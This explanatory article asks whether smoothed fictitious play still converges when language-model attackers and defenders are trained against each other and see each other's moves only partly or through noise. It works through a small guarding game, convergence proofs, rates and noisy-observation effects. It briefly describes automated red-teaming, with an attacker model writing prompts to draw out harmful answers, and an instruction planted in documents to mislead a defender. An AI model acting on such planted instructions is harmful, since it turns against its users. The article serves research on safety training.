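# Does the convergence guarantee of smoothed fictitious play hold for attacker-defender self-play when moves are partly or wholly hidden?

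## What are smoothed fictitious play, quantal response equilibrium and attacker-defender self-play?

Smoothed fictitious play is a rule by which two players can learn a game by playing it repeatedly. Each player keeps a tally of the opponent's past moves, uses it to forecast the next one, and chooses a move that does well against the forecast, with some randomness added. Economists introduced the rule in the early 1990s to repair fictitious play, a procedure for solving games that George W. Brown had described in a 1949 RAND Corporation report. When the players' interests are exactly opposed and each has finitely many moves, the smoothed rule provably converges to a quantal response equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each player responds sensibly but imperfectly to the other.

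Developers of language models have begun to train attackers and defenders against each other, in a loop that resembles two players learning a game. The convergence result for smoothed fictitious play assumes that each player sees the other's moves. Attackers and defenders often see them poorly or not at all, so the result may not carry over.

### The guarding game

A zero-sum game is a two-player game in which one side's gain always equals the other's loss. In a small example, an attacker picks attack type 1 or type 2, and at the same moment a defender picks which of the two to guard against. The table gives the attacker's payoff, and the defender loses the same amount.

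| | Defender guards 1 | Defender guards 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack type 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Attack type 2 | 1 | −1 |

The attacker loses 1 point if the defender chooses the right guard for the attack. Otherwise, a type 1 attack earns 3 points and a type 2 attack earns 1.

A defender who always guards 1 loses a point every round to type 2, and a defender who always guards 2 loses three points every round to type 1. Both sides do better with a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over a player's actions, than with a fixed choice. Let p be the probability that the attacker plays type 1, and q the probability that the defender guards 1.

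A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In this game, each side's probabilities have to leave the other side indifferent. If the defender's mix made one attack strictly better, the attacker would use only that attack, and the defender would then want a different mix. When the defender guards 1 with probability q, a type 1 attack earns −q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 4q on average, and a type 2 attack earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. These are equal when q = 2/3. When the attacker plays type 1 with probability p, the defender loses 1 − 2p on average by guarding 1 and 4p − 1 by guarding 2, which are equal when p = 1/3. So at equilibrium the attacker plays type 1 a third of the time, the defender guards 1 two thirds of the time, and the attacker earns an average of 1/3 per round, which is the value of the game. Type 1 is the more damaging attack, but the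 attacker gains nothing by using it more often, because the defender guards against it so heavily that it earns no more than type 2.

Players who are still learning are usually not at a Nash equilibrium, and the Nash gap measures how far off they are. It is the total amount the two players could gain by switching to best responses, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose both sides choose by tossing a fair coin, which gives the attacker an average of 1/2. The attacker could raise this to 1 by always playing type 1, and the defender could cut its loss to 0 by always guarding 1. Each would gain 1/2, so the Nash gap is 1.

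For anyone who means to deploy the defender, the more useful measure is its worst-case loss, which is what a fixed defender loses to an attacker that best-responds to it. Here that is the larger of 3 − 4q and 2q − 1. The coin-tossing defender has a worst-case loss of 1, and the equilibrium defender has 1/3, which is lower than for any other q. A weak attacker keeps the Nash gap above zero even when the defender is already optimal. However, a defender's worst-case loss never exceeds the value of the game by more than the Nash gap, so a small gap guarantees that the defender's worst-case loss is close to the lowest possible.

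### Fictitious play and its smoothed version

In fictitious play each player's belief is simply the empirical frequency of the opponent's moves. After round t the player updates it by

new belief = old belief + (latest move − old belief) / t

where "latest move" is 1 for the action the opponent took and 0 for every other action. The player then chooses whichever action has the highest expected payoff under the new belief. As Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, point out, each player thereby treats the opponent as someone with a fixed strategy, which is false, since the opponent is learning too. Modern accounts have both players update at once. In Brown's own version they took turns, a detail that Berger (2005), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, recovered from the early texts.

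Suppose the guarding game opens with a type 1 attack against guard 1. The attacker now believes that the defender always guards 1, and switches to type 2. The defender keeps guarding 1 as long as type 1 makes up more than a third of the attacks on its tally. After three rounds it is indifferent, and after a fourth, when one attack in four has been type 1, it prefers guard 2 and switches. This lowers the share of guard 1 on the attacker's tally, and once that share drops below two thirds, the attacker goes back to type 1. Play continues in runs like this forever. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the procedure nonetheless solves zero-sum games. In this game, the share of type 1 attacks approaches 1/3 and the share of guard 1 approaches 2/3.

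The players' behaviour does not converge with the frequencies, because each player makes a definite choice every round instead of randomising, and a tiny change in belief can flip that choice. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, give this as the reason economists came to doubt fictitious play as a model of learning: the average of past play may reach a mixed equilibrium even though the players' behaviour never does. This matters if someone intends to stop the process and keep the defender it has produced. In the guarding game, that defender would always guard 1 or always guard 2, with a worst-case loss of 1 or 3.

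Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) fixed this in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, a working paper that became a journal article the next year. They borrowed an idea from the game theorist John Harsanyi. In every round, each player's payoffs receive a small random shock that only that player sees. The player then picks the best action given its belief and its shock. The player isn't randomizing, but its choice is effectively random to the opponent, who cannot see the shock. As beliefs settle, the probabilities of each action can settle too.

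Fudenberg and Kreps did not commit themselves to a formula for those probabilities. The one in general use is the softmax, or logit, rule. If u(a) is the expected payoff of action a under the player's current belief, the player chooses a with probability

exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ exp(u(b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the actions b open to the player. The constant τ is the temperature, the amount of smoothing. Hofbauer and Sandholm recall two ways to arrive at the rule. One is to give the random shocks a particular bell-like shape, the extreme-value distribution. The other drops the shocks and has the player choose a whole probability distribution so as to maximise expected payoff plus τ times the entropy of the distribution, entropy being a measure of how evenly it spreads its weight. Machine-learning researchers will recognise the second version as entropy regularisation.

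Against a defender who guards type 1 half the time, the attacker's expected payoff is 1 from type 1 and 0 from type 2. The exact best response is to play type 1 every time. The smoothed best response plays type 1 with probability 0.73 when τ = 1 and with probability above 0.9999 when τ = 0.1. It gives every action a positive probability, so every action keeps getting tried. Smoothed fictitious play, also called stochastic fictitious play, replaces the exact best response in fictitious play with this smoothed one.

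### Quantal response equilibrium

A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a pair of strategies in which each is the smoothed best response to the other. The concept arose separately, from the study of human error. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) developed it in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* to fit the behaviour of people in laboratory games, who do not maximise perfectly. They took statistical models of noisy choice and required each player to respond noisily to the other's actual, noisy behaviour. As Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) put it in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, mistakes that lose a player more payoff are rarer. Their formula uses a precision λ, which equals 1/τ.

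In the guarding game, type 1 beats type 2 for the attacker by 4 − 6q, and guard 1 beats guard 2 for the defender by 6p − 2. The softmax rule turns these differences into two equations that have to hold together:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4 − 6q)/τ))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(6p − 2)/τ))

Solving them numerically at a few temperatures gives the following.

| Temperature τ | p (attack type 1) | q (guard 1) | Defender's worst-case loss | Nash gap |
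|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

At a high temperature, both sides choose almost uniformly at random. As τ falls, the QRE approaches the Nash equilibrium, or some of the equilibria in games with several, as McKelvey and Palfrey proved in general for the logit rule. For zero-sum games, Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, add that there is exactly one logit QRE at each temperature and that its Nash gap is at most 2τ ln(n), where n is the number of actions available to whichever player has more. For two actions, this bound is about 1.39τ, which is loose compared with the table but reliable.

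### Attacker-defender self-play

Self-play here means training in which attacker and defender learn against each other, as two models or as one model in two roles. The attacker writes prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour, the defender answers them, a judge (usually another model) scores the exchange, and both sides update on the score. For example, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-Red to attack a population of defenders that were learning at the same time. The older method is to attack a finished model, collect the attacks that work and patch the model against them. Jaques (2025), in *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, objects that this keeps finding the same few exploits and leaves the model open to new ones. A defender at equilibrium would be much better protected, because it has the lowest worst-case loss available, even against attacks nobody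 has thought of. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, prove a theorem about the safety of such a defender. They assume that a plain refusal scores zero and that a safe answer is one that scores zero or more. A defender can always refuse, so at a Nash equilibrium it averages at least zero. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the pair would not have been at equilibrium. The defender therefore answers every prompt safely, as measured by the judge's scores. However, the theorem assumes the pair is already at equilibrium, and showing that training gets there would require a convergence result for the learning process.

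### Four ways a move can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Kreps assumed that each player observes the other's action after every round, and they listed this among the simplifying assumptions they hoped to revisit. "Hidden moves" can mean at least four departures from this assumption, and the answer to the convergence question is different for each.

A player may see past moves through noise. Suppose a monitoring tool reports to the defender after each round which of two attack types it faced, and one report in five is wrong. The defender can still keep a tally, but it counts reports, not attacks. An observation channel describes this noise as a matrix giving the probability that each true action is seen as each possible signal. Here the matrix has 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it.

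A player may also see none of its opponent's past moves and learn only its own realised payoff, which is called payoff-only or bandit feedback. If it also doesn't know the payoff table, it cannot keep the tally of moves that defines fictitious play. In the guarding game, a defender who knew the table, guarded 2 and lost 3 points could work out that the attack was of type 1. Faizal and colleagues therefore withhold both the table and the opponent's actions in their "minimal information setting". Ozdaglar and colleagues note that a player in this position may not even know it has an opponent.

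A player has imperfect information when it must move within an episode without knowing everything that has happened in it, like a poker player betting against unseen cards. The guarding game has a mild form of this, since the defender commits to a guard before learning the attack, and a payoff table can represent that easily. Longer episodes are harder. An attacker might plant an instruction in one of several documents, and the defender, working through them over many steps, has to decide what to trust without knowing which one is poisoned. Even if both sides could read a complete transcript between rounds of learning, the defender's problem during the episode would be just as hard, because its strategy has to prescribe the same behaviour in all the situations it cannot tell apart. McKelvey and Palfrey's *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) covers games played in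 several steps, applying the smoothed response separately at each decision point.

Private reasoning is the least harmful thing to hide, provided it never affects the payoff. In Liu and colleagues' system, each side writes out a chain of thought before it acts. The opponent never sees this text and the judge does not score it. Two chains of thought that end in the same prompt therefore earn the same payoff against any given defender, so they count as one move in the game. The defender doesn't need to see the reasoning to keep its tally of the attacker's moves. Similarly, players in Fudenberg and Kreps's model never learn the shock behind an opponent's choice, and the learning rule uses only the choice.

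## What does the convergence theorem prove, and on what conditions?

In the 1990s, economists proved that smoothed fictitious play converges in games with two actions per player, but they had almost no results for larger games. In 2002, Hofbauer and Sandholm proved convergence for several classes of larger games, including zero-sum games.

If two players repeat a fixed zero-sum game with finitely many actions, and both use smoothed fictitious play, then with probability one their frequencies of play converge to a single quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which is the same whatever their opening moves.

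With softmax, the limit is the logit QRE, which in the guarding game at τ = 1 is p = 0.466 and q = 0.689. The theorem also covers any other choice rule produced by random payoff shocks with a positive density everywhere, as long as the choice probabilities vary smoothly with payoffs, the distribution stays the same from round to round, and the draws are independent. The two players' shocks may have different distributions, so the theorem still applies when the attacker and defender have different temperatures.

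### The conditions

The proof covers games with finitely many actions. *Stochastic fictitious play with continuous action sets* (Perkins and Leslie, 2014) extends the result to zero-sum games in which each player picks a number from a bounded interval, provided the payoff is bounded and continuous.

The convergence theorem also covers some games that aren't zero-sum. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that convergence survives if one player's payoffs are all multiplied by the same positive factor, or if a player's payoff gains a term that depends only on that player's own action. Suppose the defender loses an extra half point whenever it plays guard 1, and the attacker gains nothing from this. The game is no longer zero-sum, but the defender chooses exactly as it would in the original game if its shock to guard 1 were always half a point lower, and the theorem allows such shocks. The frequencies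 therefore still converge, to about (0.52, 0.65) at τ = 1. This argument doesn't work for a loss that depends on the combination of both players' actions.

Both players have to follow the rule, which includes not trying to influence what the other will do later (Fudenberg and Takahashi, 2011, *Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play*). Economists usually justify this short-sightedness by assuming a large population whose members meet at random, so that nobody gains by teaching a particular opponent anything. An attacker that wasted its early rounds on type 1 to lure the defender into guarding against it would break the condition. Both players also have to smooth. The danger of leaving one out is clearest with more than two players. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) studies a related softmax learning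 rule in networks of competing players. Play always converges to the unique QRE if every player has a positive temperature, but it can cycle forever if some have a temperature of zero.

Each player must know its own payoff for every pair of actions, because it must evaluate actions it did not take. It doesn't need to know the opponent's payoffs, or even that the game is zero-sum. It must also see the opponent's action without error after every round. It doesn't need to see the probabilities behind that action, because it estimates them from the tally.

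The last condition is that the latest move in round t gets a weight of 1/t. These weights shrink fast enough for the randomness of individual moves to average out, but slowly enough that their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so beliefs can move as far as they need to from any starting point. A player that instead gave every new move a weight of 1/100 would forget the distant past, which is useful against an opponent whose behaviour changes. But its belief would keep fluctuating around the equilibrium, because the effect of each new move would not shrink over time.

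The temperature stays fixed throughout, so the theorem does not cover a learner that starts out highly random and gradually becomes more exact.

### Why the frequencies settle

After each round, the attacker's frequency p moves a small step toward the attack it has just made. That attack is random, but on average it equals the attacker's smoothed best response to the defender's record. So each player's frequencies drift toward the smoothed best response to the other's. If a clock s advances by 1/t in round t, the average motion in the guarding game is

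dp/ds = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4 − 6q)/τ)) − p

dq/ds = 1 / (1 + exp(−(6p − 2)/τ)) − q

The clock slows as play continues, reaching about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds and only 14.4 after a million. Actual play scatters around the average motion, but the scatter shrinks as the steps get smaller, and in the long run play follows these equations.

Solutions of the equations come to rest only at a QRE, where both right-hand sides are zero. The proof must also show that they always get there, which isn't obvious because they don't move straight towards it. Suppose τ = 1 and both players have so far used their two moves equally often, so p = q = 0.5. Both smoothed best responses are 0.73, so p and q both rise at first, although p has to end up at 0.466. The path is a spiral, which could in principle widen or go round forever.

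Mathematicians rule this out with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path until the path comes to rest. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, constructed one that works for zero-sum games. Let x and y be the attacker's and the defender's frequencies, and let x̂ and ŷ be the smoothed best responses to y and x. Let u(x, y) be the attacker's expected payoff and H the entropy. The function L is the total amount by which the players fall short of the best they could do, counting entropy as part of the payoff:

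attacker's shortfall = [u(x̂, y) + τH(x̂)] − [u(x, y) + τH(x)]

defender's shortfall = [−u(x, ŷ) + τH(ŷ)] − [−u(x, y) + τH(y)]

L = attacker's shortfall + defender's shortfall

L is zero at a QRE and positive everywhere else. For the fair coins it is 0.24.

Because the game is zero-sum, the players' payoffs u(x, y) and -u(x, y) cancel when the shortfalls are added. The remaining terms are convex, and the entropy terms make L strictly convex, so L can have only one lowest point. L is never negative and is zero at every QRE, so every QRE is a lowest point and there can be only one.

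The second job is to make L fall. As both players adjust, the attacker's shortfall changes for two reasons. The attacker is moving toward its smoothed best response, which always reduces the shortfall. But the defender is moving too, which changes what the attacker's adjustment is worth by

C = [u(x̂, ŷ) − u(x, ŷ)] − [u(x̂, y) − u(x, y)]

C can be large enough to make the attacker's shortfall grow. In a zero-sum game, the defender's shortfall contains −C, so the two terms cancel. Only the reductions are left, and L falls.

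With softmax, there is also a bound on the speed of convergence. Faizal and colleagues show that L then equals τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance, between each player's frequencies and its smoothed best response. Substituting this into Hofbauer and Hopkins's calculation gives dL/ds ≤ −L, so L shrinks by at least a factor of e (about 2.7) with every unit of the clock, whatever the temperature.

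Because real play is random, Hofbauer and Sandholm need slightly more than this. In their example, a point moves clockwise around a circle and would stop for good at one spot, but random knocks, however small, sometimes push it past that spot and it goes round again. They therefore have to show that only a path that starts at the QRE can return to its starting point with the help of arbitrarily small knocks. The bowl shape of L guarantees this, since a small knock can't lift play far up the side.

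Hofbauer and Hopkins worked with a general class of entropy-like terms rather than random shocks. Hofbauer and Sandholm complete the argument with their own theorem about choice, which shows that for any shock distribution they allow, there is a deterministic entropy-like term that produces the same choice probabilities. Economists already knew this for softmax, and the general version extends the argument to other kinds of shock.

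### Shapley's game

Lloyd Shapley published a three-action game in 1964 that shows convergence can fail without the zero-sum condition. In one version, each player chooses 1, 2 or 3. Player 1 earns a point if the numbers match, and player 2 earns a point for choosing the number one above player 1's, with 1 counting as one above 3. The table gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| | Player 2 plays 1 | Player 2 plays 2 | Player 2 plays 3 |
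|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 plays 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random. Under ordinary fictitious play, they instead cycle through the table. From (1, 1), player 2 moves to 2, player 1 follows, player 2 moves to 3, and so on. The players compete, but both want to avoid the three cells where neither scores, and the cycle does avoid them. Together they earn one point every round, compared with 2/3 on average at the equilibrium.

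Rock-paper-scissors, which is zero-sum, also produces runs of repeated moves that get longer. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, calculates that after about 9k² rounds, each run lasts about 6k rounds. Each new run therefore makes up a shrinking share of the rounds played, and the frequencies converge. In Shapley's game, each run eventually lasts about 2.15 times as long as the one before, so a run that has just ended accounts for more than half of all rounds so far and the frequencies keep oscillating.

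A little smoothing doesn't prevent this. With softmax, uniform play is a QRE of Shapley's game at every temperature τ. But the equations for the average motion show that frequencies starting near uniform play spiral away from it when τ is below 1/6 and toward it when τ is above 1/6. In a zero-sum game, the temperature never determines whether the frequencies converge. Near the guarding game's QRE, lowering the temperature makes the frequencies circle faster, but they approach the QRE at the same rate.

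Play also converges in some games that are not zero-sum. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove convergence for games in which the players' interests coincide, for example, and Hofbauer and Hopkins note that almost every two-by-two game is equivalent, after rescaling, either to one of these or to a zero-sum game. For mixed equilibria in larger games, though, Hofbauer and Hopkins prove that unless the game is zero-sum up to rescaling, at least one smoothing rule of the kind they consider makes the equilibrium unstable.

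### How good is the defender at the end?

The players converge to a QRE, which is not a Nash equilibrium. In the guarding game at τ = 1, the attacker uses type 1 more often than it would at the Nash equilibrium, and the defender responds by guarding 1 slightly more often too. The defender loses 0.315 per round against this attacker, which is less than the value of the game, but it would lose 0.379 against an attacker that always played type 2. The defender's results against its training partner therefore overstate how well it plays.

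It is easy to see where the bound of 2τ ln(n) on the Nash gap of a QRE comes from. Each player is already maximising expected payoff plus τ times entropy, so a switch to another strategy can raise its expected payoff only by giving up at least as much of the entropy term. Entropy lies between 0 and ln(n) for a player with n actions. Neither player can therefore gain more than τ ln(n), and the bound for the two together is twice that, with n the larger number of actions. To bring the Nash gap within ε, it is enough to set

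τ ≤ ε / (2 ln(n))

For a gap of 0.1, the temperature must be at most 0.072 with two actions, 0.0072 with a thousand and 0.0036 with a million. This limit falls slowly as the number of actions grows.

Machine-learning researchers call the average of past play the average iterate and the current strategies the last iterate. Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2015), in *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play*, describe convergence of the average iterate alone as learning in a weak sense, and they modify fictitious play so that the last iterate converges too. Ordinary fictitious play gives only the weak kind of convergence. When a game has many equilibria, the average iterate approaches the set of equilibria but may never settle on one. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that it never does if a player's equilibrium strategies fill a region of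 positive volume, each of those strategies uses every action, and play starts outside the region.

Smoothing solves both problems. There is only one QRE, and because the smoothed best response is a continuous function of beliefs, the choice probabilities converge along with the beliefs. After enough rounds, the defender's current strategy is therefore close to its QRE strategy and can be kept as the result.

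"Late enough" depends heavily on the temperature. Suppose the players have almost converged, but the attacker's recorded frequency is still off by 0.01. At τ = 1, the defender's worst-case loss is then 0.35 or 0.40, depending on the direction of the error. At τ = 0.1, it is 0.59 or 0.86, because a low-temperature defender reacts sharply to small changes in its belief. Close to the QRE, the typical error in p after t rounds is about √(p(1 − p)/t), the same as for independent tosses of a biased coin, so reaching 0.01 takes more than 2,000 rounds. A defender with τ = 0.1 would eventually be more robust than one with τ = 1, but it would be much less robust for a long time before that.

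### How many rounds it takes

Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem gives no rate. Faizal and colleagues supply one for a close relative of smoothed fictitious play in which each player observes the opponent's whole mixed strategy in every round, and not just one action drawn from it. Each player moves its own strategy a fraction β of the way toward the smoothed best response. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and β stays constant, the Nash gap after K rounds is at most

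(1 − β)^K · V + 2n²β/τ + 2τ ln(n)

where V depends on the starting point. The first term is what remains of the initial error. The second comes from taking steps of finite size, and it is worse at low temperatures, where the smoothed best response changes more abruptly. The third is the gap left at the QRE itself. To get the total below ε, τ has to shrink in proportion to ε, and β then has to shrink in proportion to ε². With a suitable schedule of falling steps, the number of rounds needed is of order 1/ε². Halving the gap takes four times as long. This is a guarantee about the last iterate, but the bound also grows with n³, which makes it very weak for players with thousands of actions.

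Ordinary fictitious play can be slower. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that its Nash gap shrinks as 1/√t, which would also mean order 1/ε² rounds, but the conjecture is false. *A Counter-example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Pan and Daskalakis, 2014) showed that the gap can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n) in a simple n-by-n game, but its example needed ties between actions to be broken in an especially unhelpful way. That left open whether the conjecture held with a reasonable rule for ties. Wang showed that it does not, using a ten-by-ten game that has no ties after the first step and whose gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3), so halving the gap takes eight times as many rounds. The game couples three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long time before moving to the next, and the copies are arranged so that play in one undoes progress made in the others.

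Karlin's rate does hold for some kinds of game. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proves it for games whose payoff table is zero everywhere except on the diagonal, if the player always breaks ties in favour of the action listed first. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves it for a family of games that generalise rock-paper-scissors, if the players start from the same strategy.

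### What one player can guarantee alone

The convergence theorem requires both sides to follow the rule, so it guarantees the defender nothing if a real attacker does something else. Smoothed fictitious play has another property that holds against any opponent. Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, prove that a player who chooses by softmax against the opponent's past frequencies earns, on average over time, nearly as much as the best single action would have earned against those frequencies. Game theorists call this universal consistency, and computer scientists call it having no regret, where regret is the difference between what the player earned and what the best fixed action would have earned.

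This limits the defender's losses in the guarding game. If a share p of the attacks were type 1, the better of the two guards would have lost the smaller of 1 − 2p and 4p − 1 per round, which is never more than 1/3, the value of the game. So over a long run the defender loses at most slightly more than 1/3 per round on average against any attacker, and the size of the excess depends on the temperature. *Consistency of Vanishingly Smooth Fictitious Play* studies the case in which the temperature falls to zero over time.

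Ordinary fictitious play has no such protection. An attacker that also keeps the tally can work out which guard comes next and use the other attack. The defender then loses at least one point in every round, three times the value of the game or more. Fudenberg and Levine's later paper *Conditional Universal Consistency* (1999) makes the point in general: an opponent who can predict a deterministic rule can defeat it, so every universally consistent rule has to randomise at least some of the time. (Their 1995 paper does find that fictitious play is safe if it happens to switch actions only rarely.)

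This guarantee covers a defender that keeps learning as attacks arrive, so it does not bound the worst-case loss of a defender that is frozen and deployed. The guarantee also requires the same information as the convergence theorem, because the defender must see each attack to keep the tally.

When both players have low regret, though, the two kinds of guarantee meet. If neither could have done much better with a fixed action, then neither has a good reply to the other's average play, and the pair of averages has a small Nash gap. Dziwoki and Horčík (2026), in *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games*, use this to get a much better rate for large games. Their players add shocks from the Gumbel distribution, another name for the extreme-value distribution, to the total payoff that each action would have earned so far. For payoffs between 0 and 1, they show that after

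T = (2 + √(2 ln(n)))² / ε²

rounds the averages have a Nash gap of at most ε, with probability at least one half. If a run fails, the players can start again, so the expected number of rounds is of order log(n)/ε². For a gap of 0.1, T is about 3,300 with a thousand actions and about 5,300 with a million.

This process differs from Hofbauer and Sandholm's in two ways. First, the shocks stay the same size while total payoffs grow, so the temperature relative to average payoffs falls in proportion to 1/t. With a thousand actions and a target gap of 0.1, it drops from 0.77 after ten rounds to about 0.002 at the end. Second, the bound applies only to the average iterate. A developer relying on it would have to deploy a defender that mixes its actions in the proportions it used over all of training, because the final round's strategy might be much easier to exploit.

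## What happens when past moves are seen only through noise?

Smoothed fictitious play converges when each player sees the other's action correctly after every round. On a computer network, neither side can count on this, because intrusion detectors miss some attacks and mislabel others, and an attacker often has to guess how the defence responded. *Security Games with Decision and Observation Errors* (Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar, 2010) studies how smoothed fictitious play behaves when both players observe each other's actions unreliably.

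### Correcting for a known error rate

In their model, an attacker and a defender play the same game over and over, and each sees the other's actions through an observation channel that makes errors independently from round to round. The payoffs don't have to be zero-sum, and neither side knows the other's. Take again the monitoring tool that misreports one attack in five. If the attacker plays type 1 with frequency p, the share of type 1 in the defender's reports approaches

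p′ = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

With more actions, the same calculation is a matrix multiplication, p′ = Cp. Each column of the channel matrix C lists the probabilities of the possible reports for one true action.

After each round, a player who knows C can update its tally of reports and multiply the tally by the inverse of C to estimate the true frequencies. It then computes the smoothed best response to this estimate and draws its next action from that response. In the example, the defender estimates p as (p′ − 0.2)/0.6. Early on, this estimate can be negative. If only 10% of the reports are of type 1, for instance, it is −1/6. The defender can still use it, because the softmax rule requires only expected payoffs, which can be calculated from a negative frequency too. The estimate approaches the true frequency as reports accumulate.

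Noise slows the defender's learning because dividing by 0.6 magnifies the random error in the tally. The defender needs about three times as many rounds to estimate p = 1/3 as accurately as it could without noise. If the tool misreported 45% of attacks, the defender would need more than a hundred times as many. If it misreported half, p′ would be 0.5 whatever the attacker did, and C would have no inverse.

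Nguyen and colleagues prove that when each side has two actions, the continuous-time equations for the average motion converge, apart from degenerate cases such as the 50% channel. If both sides know their channels, the limit is a QRE of the original game. The proof does not cover larger games, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that actual play may not converge even when the equations do.

The theorem also holds when the players are wrong about their channels. Play still converges, but usually to a different point. A player who ignores the noise is a special case, because it behaves as if the error rate were zero.

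### The guarding game with a blurred view

Suppose the attacker sees the wrong guard 20% of the time and treats every report as correct, while the defender sees every attack correctly. Let the temperature be close to zero, so that smoothing makes no difference. If the defender guarded 1 two thirds of the time, as it should, the attacker would see guard 1 only 60% of the time. Type 1 would look profitable, the attacker would use it more, and the defender would respond by guarding 1 more. This continues until the attacker sees guard 1 two thirds of the time, which requires 0.2 + 0.6q = 2/3, or q = 7/9.

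The defender's worst-case loss is then 5/9, up from 1/3. But the attacker's average payoff in training is still 1/3, the same as at the Nash equilibrium, so a developer who tracks only that average would miss the problem. The developer could detect it by averaging the payoff separately for each type of attack. Type 1 attacks earn −1/9 on average and type 2 attacks earn 5/9, and the overall average is 1/3 because the attacker uses type 1 a third of the time.

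| Guards the attacker misreads | Attack type 1 (p) | Guard 1 (q) | Attacker's training payoff | Defender's worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If the attacker misreads the guard more than a third of the time, its reports show guard 1 less than two thirds of the time, even if the defender always guards 1. The attacker therefore always plays type 1, and the defender always guards 1. The attacker loses a point every round in training, which makes the defender look excellent. But a new attacker that always played type 2 would win a point every round.

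Now suppose that only the defender's view is blurred, again by 20%. The attacker settles at p = 2/9 and the defender stays at 2/3, with a worst-case loss of 1/3. The defender's mix has to keep the attacker indifferent, so it depends on what the attacker sees. In this example, better monitoring for the defender would do nothing for its robustness, while better monitoring for its training partner would help a great deal. (This holds only while the defender misreads fewer than a third of the attacks. Beyond that, the defender always guards 1, and the attacker beats it with type 2.)

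Errors in carrying out moves do less damage here than errors in observing them. Nguyen and colleagues also model players who sometimes carry out a different action from the one they chose. If the defender plays the wrong guard by mistake 20% of the time and the attacker sees the guard actually in place, the defender ends up choosing guard 1 with probability 7/9. Guard 1 is then in place two thirds of the time, and the worst-case loss stays at 1/3. This happens even if neither side knows about the mistakes.

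Correcting for the wrong amount of noise can be as bad as not correcting at all. If the true error rate is 20% and the attacker corrects for 10%, the defender settles on guarding 1 with probability 13/18, with a worst-case loss of 4/9. If the attacker corrects for 30%, the probability is 11/18 and the worst-case loss, from type 1, is 5/9, the same as with no correction. An attacker that thinks its reports are wrong 80% of the time reads them backwards and chooses type 1 when the defender is mostly guarding 1. Play still converges, but to type 1 against guard 1 or type 2 against guard 2, depending on the start. The attacker loses a point every round in both cases, and the defender's worst-case loss is 1 in the first and 3 in the second.

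### Larger games

The extension to more actions below is derived here, using a result of Hofbauer and Hopkins; neither they nor Nguyen and colleagues state it.

An attacker that takes reports at face value evaluates each attack against the reported guards. In the long run, its estimate of what attack i earns against guard j is therefore an average of i's payoffs over all the guards that j might look like. The defender averages in the same way over attacks. So both players end up behaving as if they saw each other perfectly but were playing a different game, which can be called the effective game. If A is the attacker's payoff table, C the channel through which the attacker sees guards and D the channel through which the defender sees attacks, then

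attacker's effective payoffs = AC

defender's effective losses = DᵀA

These two tables are generally different, so the effective game is not zero-sum.

Suppose, though, that errors don't depend on the true action. With probability 1 − δ the report is right, and with probability δ a substitute replaces it, drawn from some fixed distribution v. Uniform noise, in which the substitute is equally likely to be any action, is the obvious example. Then

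AC = (1 − δ)A + δ(Av)1ᵀ

where 1 is a column of ones. The attacker's payoffs shrink by the factor 1 − δ, and each attack gains a bonus equal to δ times what it would earn against v. The bonus depends only on the attacker's own action. If the defender's channel has the same form, its losses shrink by some factor and gain a term that depends only on its own guard. The convergence theorem already allows both kinds of change. In the terms of Hofbauer and Hopkins, the game is linearly equivalent to a zero-sum game, because their test compares only how payoffs change when both players shift probability between actions, and a bonus on one's own action drops out of that comparison.

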